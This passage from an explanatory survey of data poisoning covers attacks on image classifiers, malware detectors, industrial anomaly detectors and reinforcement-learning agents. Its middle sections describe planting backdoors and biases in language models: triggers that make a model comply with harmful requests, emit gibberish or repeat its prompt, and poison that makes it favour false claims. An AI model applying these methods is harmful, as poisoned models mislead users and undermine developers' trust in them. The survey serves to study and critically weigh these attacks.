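| IMDB film reviews, BERT | 136 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult census data, small network | 45 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

At a rate of 1, an attack on a CIFAR-10 group added one poisoned image for each training image already in the group, doubling its size. The added images equalled about 0.7 per cent of the 25,000 training images. An attack on a larger group would need proportionally more poisoned images.

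These are also the worst-hit groups, picked out after the experiment. An attacker who chose well could do this much damage, but the typical group suffered less. The attacker in the table also knew the design of the victim's network. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, ResNet-50, damage at a rate of 1 fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points.

### The impossibility result

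Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms cannot resist subpopulation attacks. The proof assumes two classes, k non-overlapping groups of data, and a learner that can identify each input's group. It also assumes that the learner gives each group the label most common among that group's training examples.

With n training examples, the smallest group has at most n/k members. The attacker adds a copy of each member with the opposite label, so that the learner sees every input in the group once with each label. Nothing in the data shows which labels are genuine, so the learner can only guess, and one more poisoned example would decide the vote. (Strictly, this last example could take the attack one over n/k.)

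If the groups are of unequal size, the attack can use far fewer poisoned examples. With 1,000 examples in five groups, n/k is 200. But if the smallest group makes up 1 per cent of the population the examples come from, 20 poisoned examples suffice more than 99 per cent of the time.

The theorem covers only some groups and learners. It guarantees that an attack on the smallest group needs few poisoned examples, but the attacker may want to target a different group. Real neural networks also do not classify examples strictly group by group. At a rate of 2, a group has two poisoned examples for each genuine one, so a learner that followed the majority would get the whole group wrong. In the experiments, no group fell to zero accuracy.

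The result also applies only to defences that work from the training data alone. A person looking at the pictures can tell which labels are false, and a carefully labelled validation set that covers the group would reveal the damage. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that building such a set requires some idea of which groups an attacker might choose.

### Easy and hard targets

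The success rate of targeted attacks varies widely between targets, which published averages do not show. In Xu and colleagues' test on airplane pictures, the attack succeeded in all eight training runs for 59 per cent of the combinations of picture and wrong class. For another 17 per cent, it succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of runs.

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to recognise easy targets without attacking them. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs (passes through the training set) and recorded how often the networks classified each test picture correctly during training. The attack succeeded in 47 per cent of runs on the 50 airplanes classified correctly most often, and in 94 per cent on the 50 classified correctly least often.

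Part of that gap is trivial, because clean networks already get many of the low-scoring pictures wrong. Poisoning succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on one picture of a car. But clean networks had recognised that picture as a car less than 3 per cent of the time, so an attacker who only wanted it misclassified would not have needed poison.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network and chose targets that every clean run had classified correctly by the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2 per cent of the high-scoring targets and 28.4 per cent of the low-scoring ones. Bullseye polytope, a later method that surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space, succeeded on 49.8 and 94.7 per cent respectively.

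These feature-collision results are far below the 100 per cent reported in 2018. Here the network had to separate ten classes instead of two and had more training images than features, so it was probably less able to fit each poisoned image exactly.

A target is easier to attack if clean networks learn its label late or keep changing their prediction during training. A clean network's final confidence is a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed. In one comparison of two sets of airplanes, clean networks finished training with an average confidence of at least 99.8 per cent on both sets, yet the attack succeeded on 47 per cent of the airplanes with the steadiest training history and 91 per cent of the others. Success also depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. Pictures of ships were misclassified as the easiest wrong class in 93 per cent of runs and as the hardest in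 67 per cent.

Adding more poisoned data only partly helps against hard targets. Increasing the poisoning rate from 1 to 5 per cent raised the attack success rate on ten hard targets from 64 to 73 per cent, while attacks on ten easy targets succeeded 70 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent.

The score is most useful for targets with very high or very low scores. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient alignment was only −0.14, so it predicts little about an ordinary picture. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest-scoring targets were often harder to poison than the highest-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class, which makes the training history erratic.

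Attackers who can't copy the victim's set-up do even worse. Xu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge because, they write, attacks prepared on substitute models show a severe drop in performance. They cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and others. But Huang and colleagues describe MetaPoison's images as effective against networks of unknown design.

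Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets, because averages overstate what an attack can do. That is the right test for an attacker who needs one particular file misclassified. But a malware writer can produce dozens of variants of a program and poison the detector to misclassify whichever is easiest, so the average understates what that attacker can do.

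## Hidden triggers and inserted biases

A backdoor attack targets every input that contains a trigger. Lan and colleagues' poison affected one app, TikTok, whereas a successful backdoor lets through any malware the attacker marks with the trigger. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the attacker's ideal as a backdoored model that agrees with a model trained on clean data on every ordinary input, while the trigger changes only the backdoored model's answer.

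### How a model learns a trigger

The straight-line program from the first invented example shows the mechanism. It learned from three harmless files with values of 1, 2 and 3 and three malicious files with values of 7, 8 and 9, and flagged everything above 5. Suppose it also uses a second feature, t, which is 1 if a file contains a certain meaningless marker and 0 if it doesn't:

f(x, t) = a + bx + ct

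None of the six files has the marker. The attacker now contributes a harmless program with a value of 6 and the marker, correctly labelled harmless. The old line gives this program 0.66, which would be a false alarm. Training can remove the error by setting c to −0.66, which does not change the scores of the other six files because their t is 0. The boundary stays at exactly 5 for files without the marker but moves to 9.2 for files with it, so all three malicious files would pass if their owner added the marker.

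The trigger gains weight only if it helps predict something the other features don't. If the attacker's program had a value of 2, the old line would already predict 0.03 for it, and c would be only −0.03.

The attacker therefore needs to influence both the training data and the malicious file. The program gives the marker weight only if it was trained on the poisoned file, and it still catches a malicious file that lacks the marker, because the ordinary boundary applies.

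Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors of this kind for image-recognition networks in *BadNets* (2017). They considered a customer who outsources all training and can only test the result, and one who downloads a trained network and fine-tunes it. Severi and colleagues argue that neither case fits security companies, which prefer to control their own training.

### Marking malware

Severi and colleagues' attacker instead uploads harmless files that carry a trigger to a service such as VirusTotal. Antivirus engines correctly label them harmless, the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, and the attacker later adds the trigger to malware. The trigger is a combination of feature values. To choose it, the attacker uses SHAP, a method of explaining a model's decisions that splits the score for each file into one contribution per feature:

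score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

A positive contribution pushes the score towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how strongly it affects the score and in which direction. In one strategy, the attacker picks the most influential features and gives them values for which the detector has little evidence either way, so that a small amount of poison can outweigh that evidence.

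A second strategy blends in better. It picks the feature that points most strongly to harmless software, gives it a value common among harmless files, discards all files without that value, and repeats the process with the remaining files. Real harmless files share the resulting combination, which makes the poison hard to filter out.

The main tests used EMBER, a public collection of features from Windows programs, with 600,000 labelled training files. Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 of them, or 1 per cent, with a trigger of 8 features out of 2,351. A detector built from boosted trees then caught, on average, less than 3 per cent of the marked malware that a clean detector had recognised. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 per cent on average. Fooling a neural network took a larger trigger. The network caught about 5 per cent of marked malware when the trigger had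 32 features and 0.75 per cent when it had 128.

These results assume that the attacker can set any feature. In a real program, many features depend on one another or are scrambled summaries of the file's contents, and Severi and colleagues' tool could reliably change only 17. They call the loss of effectiveness slight. But in their tests of defences, which used those 17 features and the same 1 per cent of poison, the undefended boosted trees still caught 56 to 83 per cent of marked malware, depending on the strategy. The tool also broke some of the malware, and only 61 to 66 per cent of the samples it managed to mark still behaved maliciously when run.

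Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, made a trigger that works in real files by adding three sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program file), which left the program's behaviour unchanged. They put this trigger in the harmless files most similar to one chosen piece of malware. This choice fits the invented example, in which the marker gained weight only from a harmless file that looked malicious.

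They repeated the attack for 23,400 pieces of malware from 234 families, adding poisoned data until detection of the marked malware fell to a set level. The table shows the average share of the training data they had to poison and the detectors' accuracy on ordinary test files.

| Marked malware still detected | Poison, boosted trees | Accuracy | Poison, neural network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
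| At most 50% | 4.10% | 97.85% | 3.70% | 95.42% |
| At most 20% | 6.30% | 97.54% | 5.20% | 95.26% |
| 0% | 8.70% | 97.12% | 7.50% | 94.91% |

Before the attack, the two detectors had accuracies of 97.87 and 95.72 per cent, so a check of overall accuracy would probably miss the poison. Shapira and colleagues also tried the attack on several real samples of the WannaCry ransomware. At a poisoning rate of 8 per cent, the detectors missed all of them.

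According to the paper's abstract, detection falls from 99.23 per cent to as low as 0 per cent, depending on the amount of poison. The zero matches the results in the table, but the starting figure is doubtful because, in the body of the paper, 99.23 per cent is the share of attacks on whole malware families that a proposed defence detected.

In this experiment, 8.7 per cent was about 52,000 files. Security companies train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, according to Severi and colleagues, so poisoning the same share would take millions. Shapira and colleagues accept that a fully successful attack would need a few million poisoned files. They suggest that an attacker could upload them from a large network of hijacked computers, or hide the trigger in a popular code library so that other people's harmless programs carry it. Either method would be a large operation for one piece of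 malware.

One poisoned file was enough in the invented example because no clean file contained the marker. Ordinary Windows programs, however, already have about seven sections, give or take three, so some unpoisoned malware probably resembles a trigger based on section count and contradicts the poison. A larger dataset would contain more such malware. In text, a trigger can be a string of characters that appears in no clean example.

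### 250 documents

A large language model acquires its general abilities in pretraining, from a huge collection of text divided into tokens (words or parts of words). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether inserting a backdoor at this stage depends on the poisoning rate or on the number of poisoned documents. Developers train larger models on more text, so if success depends on the rate, an attacker needs more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model.

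The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

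Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack worked if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without turning the model into a chatbot. They measured perplexity, which rises as the tokens in a text become less probable. They compared the perplexity of the models' output after 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

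The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on the larger model even though that model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

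The number of poisoned documents a model had seen also predicted when the backdoor appeared. Models of different sizes learned it after seeing similar numbers, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took Pythia, a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, but when many of them fell into the same training step, more were needed in total. They suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate steps, but they did not test this.

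### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it had little effect on the attack. They summarise the results in a fitted formula for the success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

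success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The exponent shrinks quickly towards zero as β grows, and then n hardly matters. According to the formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same data, so these figures are only a rough guide.

They found much the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

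Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. Larger datasets draw on more sources that an attacker could corrupt, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. This conclusion is reasonable for the model sizes they tested. But the 250 documents must end up in the training data, so the attacker may have to publish many more, as with the copies of TikTok.

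### Does a backdoor survive further training?

In the invented example, more training on clean files would never remove the backdoor, because the weight c is not used for files without the marker. Neural networks have no parameter that is used only for the trigger, so clean training can gradually change what they learned from the poisoned data.

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

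Before releasing a model, developers also train it to be helpful and safe, which is called post-training. To simulate this, Souly and colleagues taught the models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30 per cent. However, this training taught the models the opposite of the backdoor's behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

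Souly and colleagues did not put the 72 models with the gibberish backdoor through any post-training, so their results don't show that 250 documents can permanently corrupt a chatbot. They write that they have not demonstrated a complete attack from poisoned page to finished product. The results also leave open what happens in models with more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish and a switch of language are simple behaviours, and a more complex backdoor, such as one that makes a model insert a subtle security flaw into code, might take many more examples.

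In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoning survive post-training. They pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned. They then applied two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers so that it favours the one people preferred.

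They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. Three of their four attacks passed:

- After one trigger, models produced gibberish, in up to 100 per cent of answers. Zhang and colleagues note that the owner of a website could place such a trigger in its pages to stop chatbots from using them.
- After another, models repeated the text of their prompt, which may contain private information. The larger models were more vulnerable to this.
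- Without any trigger, models favoured certain products or false statements.

The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but post-training removed this behaviour. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5 per cent of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. A more capable model might keep it after post-training.

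The gibberish attack survived even at a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent. All of these models read the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the absolute amount of poison. In absolute terms, its results agree quite well with those of Souly and colleagues. The attack clearly worked with 1 million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, while Souly and colleagues' attack worked with about 420,000 and failed with about 168,000. The comparison is rough, because the two teams wrote their poisoned documents differently and only Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training. It still suggests that an attacker wouldn't need vastly more poison to make a gibberish backdoor survive post-training.

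Later work on fine-tuning supports the idea that a small number of poisoned examples is enough to insert a backdoor, but also shows that the backdoor can be fragile. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests (2 per cent), within a fine-tuning set of 24,500. The model then complied with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that included the trigger. Later DPO training on clean data deactivated the backdoor. The attack poisoned fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, so the experiment is not a repetition of the test with 250 documents.

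Whether a backdoor survives may depend on whether later training opposes it. Post-training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor it removed in both experiments was one that made models comply with them. It contains little that would discourage a model from repeating its prompt after an odd string of characters. But Hubinger and others reported in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. They inserted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which may have made them more durable than any that an outsider could insert through web pages.

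### Biases that need no trigger

A backdoor can act as a bias when its trigger is an ordinary name. Souly and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wan and others in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. If the phrase is a politician's name, the backdoor biases the model against that politician.

Zhang and colleagues' attack on beliefs used no trigger. They wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, and chose which side of each the model should favour. In the factual comparisons, they always chose the false side, such as that California is larger than Texas. The poisoned documents were conversations in which a user asked for the comparison in various ways and the assistant always favoured the chosen side. After post-training, they asked the models new versions of the questions and checked which of two prepared answers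 the models gave the higher probability. The poisoned models consistently favoured the attacker's side.

That measure shows a shift in preference, but not how often a model would generate the false answer in conversation. The attack also used a lot of text, 100 million tokens in total, or about a million per comparison if Zhang and colleagues divided it evenly. They did not test this attack with less text.

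The finding that a fixed number of documents is enough probably doesn't carry over to biases of this kind. Clean text never mentions a secret trigger, but it does mention the size of Texas, and a larger dataset mentions it more often. The attacker should therefore need poison in proportion to the clean text on the same subject, much as Jagielski and colleagues' attacks on groups needed poison in proportion to the size of the group. A false claim about a little-known drug would take less poison to insert than one about aspirin. This matters for medical misinformation in training text, which Alber and others studied in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, because patients ask about rare treatments too and few of them could recognise a wrong answer.

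Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tried to insert a bias against speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with AAVE prompts paired with toxic, stereotyped answers. They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in Standard American English, and scored the answers with Detoxify, a program that rates how toxic a text is. The table shows the scores for AAVE prompts, with those for Standard American English in brackets.

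| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | 1-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.60 (0.30) | 5.30 (0.80) |
| About 4,000 | 4 | 1.01 (0.04) | 1.75 (1.66) |
| About 4,000 | 40 | 7.99 (1.79) | 3.42 (1.21) |
| About 4,000 | 200 | 23.84 (11.5) | 35.07 (4.47) |
| 15,000 | 50 | 0.96 (0.61) | 16.58 (0.35) |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.36 (0.56) | 1.45 (0.49) |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 (7.40) | 2.43 (1.82) |

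In every row, the answers to AAVE prompts were more toxic, and some of the gaps are very large, but the results are too erratic to support much more than that. The 3-billion model was less toxic than its unpoisoned version in four of the six poisoned settings. With 200 poisoned examples, adding clean data nearly tripled the smaller model's score but reduced the larger model's to almost zero. Neither the number of poisoned examples nor the poisoning rate therefore predicts the outcome. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, although the smaller model had the higher score in three of the six poisoned settings. They give one score per setting and no margin of error.

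They also used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the answers for racial stereotypes. It flagged them in 72 per cent of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers at the highest poisoning rate, often in answers that Detoxify had rated as harmless, which suggests that toxicity scores alone can miss stereotypes. For two other models, Qwen and Mistral, the share stayed between 32 and 50 per cent at every poisoning rate. Abbas and colleagues give no figure for clean versions of those two, so the poison may not be the cause.

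They describe the dialect as a trigger. Unlike a secret phrase, it appears in people's normal writing, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to their messages. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, this is an attack on a subpopulation, and therefore targeted.

Most inserted biases are targeted in the same sense, because the attacker chooses which questions they affect. A model that recommends one brand of printer to everybody may still answer all other questions normally. Zhang and colleagues call their attack on beliefs global because it can affect any user, but it is still targeted at particular questions. False claims about one drug are targeted for the same reason, and so are false claims about medicine as a whole if the attacker wants the model to stay reliable on everything else. An attack meant to make the model wrong or hostile on every subject would be untargeted.

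## Poisoning the environment in which data are collected

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker wrote or edited the poisoned examples. An attacker can also leave the dataset alone and change what the developer's cameras, sensors or programs record. Researchers call this environment poisoning.

Suppose a company sends camera cars through a town to photograph road signs for a self-driving system. An attacker could alter the scene by putting a sticker on a sign, or alter the measurement by shining a light into the camera lens. Both count as environment poisoning because the dataset faithfully records something staged or false, and the attacker never needs access to the dataset. Breaking into the company's storage to edit a picture does not count, because it alters the stored record.

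Some ordinary protections do not stop this kind of attack. NIST suggests protecting a cleaned dataset with mechanisms that attest to its origin and integrity. The picture of the sign with the sticker would pass these checks, because it came from the company's own camera and nobody has edited it since.

If a car whose model is already trained misreads the same sign because of the sticker, the attack is evasion. The car may also send its pictures back to the company for the next round of training, in which case the same sticker can also poison the training data.

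An attacker who puts stickers on road signs during data collection is more likely to create a backdoor by choosing speed-limit signs that are faded or half hidden. The model might rely on the sticker to recognise signs it can't read, just as the invented file-sorting program gave weight to a meaningless marker only when the other features pointed to the wrong answer. A car might then mistake a stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign. Putting stickers on stop signs may do little for the attacker, because the people who label the pictures will still label them as stop signs and the model may learn to ignore stickers.

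### Fake traffic and worm signatures

The earliest known poisoning attack corrupted data through the environment in which they were collected. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a program that finds signatures for worms that change most of their bytes with every copy. Polygraph looks for the few bytes that usually have to stay the same for the worm to exploit its victim's security flaw.

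The defender's worm-detection system learns from a pool of suspicious network messages and a pool of innocent ones. The defender can fill the suspicious pool by using honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has an honest reason to contact, or by collecting everything sent by a machine that has been scanning the network for targets. In the attack, the worm sends a harmless fake message along with each copy of itself, from the same machine to the same address. Both methods put the fake in the suspicious pool, so the worm's author doesn't need to know which one the defender uses.

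Polygraph expects some innocent messages in the suspicious pool and tries to separate them out by grouping. Each message starts in its own group. The program then repeatedly merges the two groups whose shared strings would cause the fewest false alarms on innocent traffic. Perdisci and colleagues estimate the chance of a false alarm by assuming that each byte of a shared string has the same probability p of appearing in an innocent message. For n shared bytes, the chance is

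pⁿ

so longer shared strings look like better signatures. Each fake contains a long random string that it shares only with the copy of the worm it accompanies, and it lacks the worm's fixed bytes. If two copies of the worm share 6 fixed bytes, and each copy shares 20 random bytes with its fake, p²⁰ is far smaller than p⁶. Polygraph therefore pairs each copy with its fake and produces signatures from random bytes that no later copy will contain. It could avoid this mistake by comparing all possible groupings, but that would take too much computation.

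Polygraph's developers had reported that it could tolerate a suspicious pool with at least 80 per cent noise. In simulations by Perdisci and colleagues, 50 per cent deliberate noise was enough to stop it from reliably producing useful signatures. A worm reaches that rate by sending one fake for every copy of itself, if the pool contains nothing else. Most attackers could not poison half of the data, but a worm can do so with almost no extra effort because it generates the traffic that the defender wants to study.

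### False readings in a water plant

Industrial plants use detectors that learn what normal sensor readings look like and raise an alarm when readings depart from normal. Because pumps, valves and sensors change with age, developers often retrain these detectors on recent operating data. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tested whether an attacker who controls a sensor could exploit this retraining.

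Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. If yₖᵢ is the reading of sensor i at time k and ŷₖᵢ is the reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when

min over k of (max over i of |ŷₖᵢ − yₖᵢ|) > τ

where k runs over a short window of time and τ is the threshold. In other words, at every moment in the window at least one sensor must be off by more than τ. The rule prevents a brief spike in one reading from setting off an alarm.

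An attacker might want to report a low water level in a full tank, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. A sudden false report would set off the detector's alarm, so the attacker starts with readings that are only slightly wrong. These raise no alarm, so they enter the next training set, and the retrained detector accepts slightly larger errors. The attacker repeats this until the detector accepts the planned false report. The attack is targeted because the detector must accept that report but still work normally on genuine readings, since a burst of false alarms would alert the staff.

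Kravchik and colleagues used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. They chose seven recorded attacks that falsified the water level in a tank. The recordings lacked the true levels during those attacks, so the researchers applied the same falsifications to data from normal operation. They assumed the attacker knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule.

The simpler of two methods moved the readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raised no alarm. It succeeded in all seven cases when the detector modelled two time points together, and in six with 10, 20 or 30 time points. The method needed 1 to 39 poisoned sequences, each long enough to cover a normal cycle of the signal. The other method, which used gradients, succeeded in four to six cases, depending on how many time points the detector modelled together.

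These results depend heavily on the threshold. It was 0.2 for four attacks and 0.1 for the other three, on readings scaled to a range of 1, so a reading could be wrong by a fifth or a tenth of its range without an alarm. Kravchik and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the SWaT data. With lower thresholds, the attacks needed more poison, and below a certain level the attack they examined most closely became impossible.

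*Can't Boil This Frog*, published earlier in 2020, reached the opposite conclusion. It also tested autoencoders on SWaT data, and they withstood poisoning in all ten relevant attacks. Since the plant and the type of detector were the same, the results probably differ because of the settings and the method of attack. Plant operators can't infer much from either result without testing their own detector.

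A longer attack is also riskier for the attacker. The controller receives the same false readings as the detector, so the poisoning may disturb the plant. In simulations with artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost anything, but they expect human operators to notice a long campaign. They doubt that spare sensors would help much, because an attacker who can reach one sensor can usually reach the others in the same place.

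### Objects in front of a camera

A backdoor's trigger can also be an object that people wear. NIST cites work by Wenger and others, who poisoned face recognition systems using objects such as sunglasses and earrings. To activate such a backdoor, the attacker only has to wear the object in front of the camera.

An attack that uses a physical trigger isn't always environment poisoning. An attacker who photographs people wearing the earrings and stores the pictures under somebody else's name has falsified the record. In environment poisoning, an employee might instead wear the earrings whenever the company's door camera collects training pictures. Every picture and name is genuine, yet the network may come to associate the earrings with that employee, and an accomplice wearing them might get through the door.

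This would be a clean-label attack, which NIST says typically takes more poisoned examples than an attack with false labels. As with the road signs, the object is more likely to become a trigger if the ordinary features are hard to make out, for example in poor light.

### Changing the rewards an agent receives

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a numerical reward and leads to another state. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest average reward. All of its training data come from the environment.

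Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied an attacker who wants the agent to adopt a particular policy, π†. The attacker changes the environment until

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε

for every other policy π. Here ρ is a policy's average reward per step in the altered environment, and ε is the margin by which the attacker's policy must win.

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. A normal agent learns to choose the first action. The attacker wants the second action's reward to exceed the first's by 0.1. It starts 0.4 lower, so the attacker must change the rewards by at least 0.5 in total, but can divide this change between the two actions in different ways.

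| Rewards | First action | Second action | Total change | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first changed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both changed | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the neighbours of π†, which are the policies that differ from it in a single state. In an environment with 100 states and two actions, the attacker therefore needs to check 100 policies rather than all 2¹⁰⁰.

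The neighbours also determine how much the attacker must change the rewards. The change needed for each neighbour is the amount by which its average reward exceeds that of π†, plus the margin, all divided by the share of time the neighbour spends in the state where it differs from π†. If the result is negative, no change is needed. In the example with one state, the change is (1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1)/1 = 0.5. If the agent spent only a tenth of its time in that state, the same gap in average reward would require a change of 5, because the altered reward would count in only one step out of ten.

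The size of the smallest successful attack is at most these amounts combined and at least the largest of them multiplied by α/2. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how independent the agent's next state is of its present state and action. With a single state, α is 1, so the limits are 0.25 and 0.5. The table shows that the attacker can reach the lower limit if size is measured by the largest single change. If size is measured by the total change, the minimum equals the upper limit.

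### Changing where actions lead

The attacker can also change the transitions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rather than the rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a program that manages a shop's stock, which changes with supply and demand. A competitor could alter the transitions by buying up certain goods, without tampering with the shop's computers.

Changing transitions does not always let an attacker impose the target policy. In the environment with one state, every action leads back to that state, so changing transitions cannot make an action with a reward of 0.6 better than one with a reward of 1.0. The attack also fails if all states and actions give nearly the same reward, because no state is much worse than the others. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the attack works if the long-term prospects under the target policy are good enough to outweigh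 any immediate loss. In their construction, the unwanted actions lead more often to the state with the worst prospects. The lower limit on how much the attacker must change the transitions rises with the target policy's initial disadvantage. It falls when states differ greatly in their prospects, because a small change in where an action leads then has a larger effect.

They simulated both kinds of attack on a chain of four states, where the agent could move left or right. The attacker wanted the agent to go right in every state. Changing the rewards always worked, though a larger margin required larger changes. Changing the transitions could not work when the margin was above 0.85.

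### Attacking an agent while it learns

In the attacks described so far, the attacker alters the environment before the agent chooses a policy. Rakhsha and colleagues also studied an agent that starts without knowing the environment and learns from the feedback to each action. The attacker can alter that feedback at every step, so the changes add up over time.

For this attacker, the two ways of changing the rewards in the table are no longer equally good. If the attacker changes both rewards, it alters the agent's reward by 0.25 at every step, even after the agent has learned to choose the second action. If it lowers only the first reward, it alters the agent's reward by 0.5, but only when the agent tries the first action. A good learning algorithm tries that action less and less often, so the average change per step falls towards zero. In simulations with UCRL, a standard learning algorithm,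 attacks that left the target policy's rewards and transitions unchanged had this pattern, while the amount of change the other attacks required kept growing with time.

The theory relies on strong assumptions. The attacker knows every reward and transition probability in the original environment, though not the agent's algorithm. Every policy must eventually visit every state. The agent must find the best policy or, if it learns while acting, make mistakes in a shrinking share of its steps. In an extended version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change rewards and transitions together, which reduced the amount of change needed. They also covered agents that value early rewards more than later ones, as many common algorithms do.

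The attacker in these models can also alter the reward every time the agent takes an unwanted action, which is very different from poisoning a few examples among many clean ones. If the attacker in the one-state environment could alter only 1 per cent of the rewards for the first action, it would have to lower each of those by 50 to reduce the average by 0.5. Rewards of that size would be easy to spot in an environment where rewards are normally 1.0 or less.

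Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, criticise the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. Their attacker sits between the environment and the agent and changes the reward and next state that the agent receives. The attacker only has to know which states can follow each action. With probability δ, the attack replaces the true next state with one chosen at random from that list, so the transition probability the agent sees is

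(1 − δ)·P(s′) + δ/m

where P(s′) is the true probability of moving to state s′ and m is the number of possible next states. The replacement is always a state that could really have followed, which makes it harder to notice. However, the attacker can only make the outcome more random and can't steer the agent to a chosen state, so much of the work may fall to the altered rewards. Li and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze. Because it changes messages on their way to the agent and leaves the environment itself as it was, it belongs with the false sensor readings.

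### Planted content and software agents

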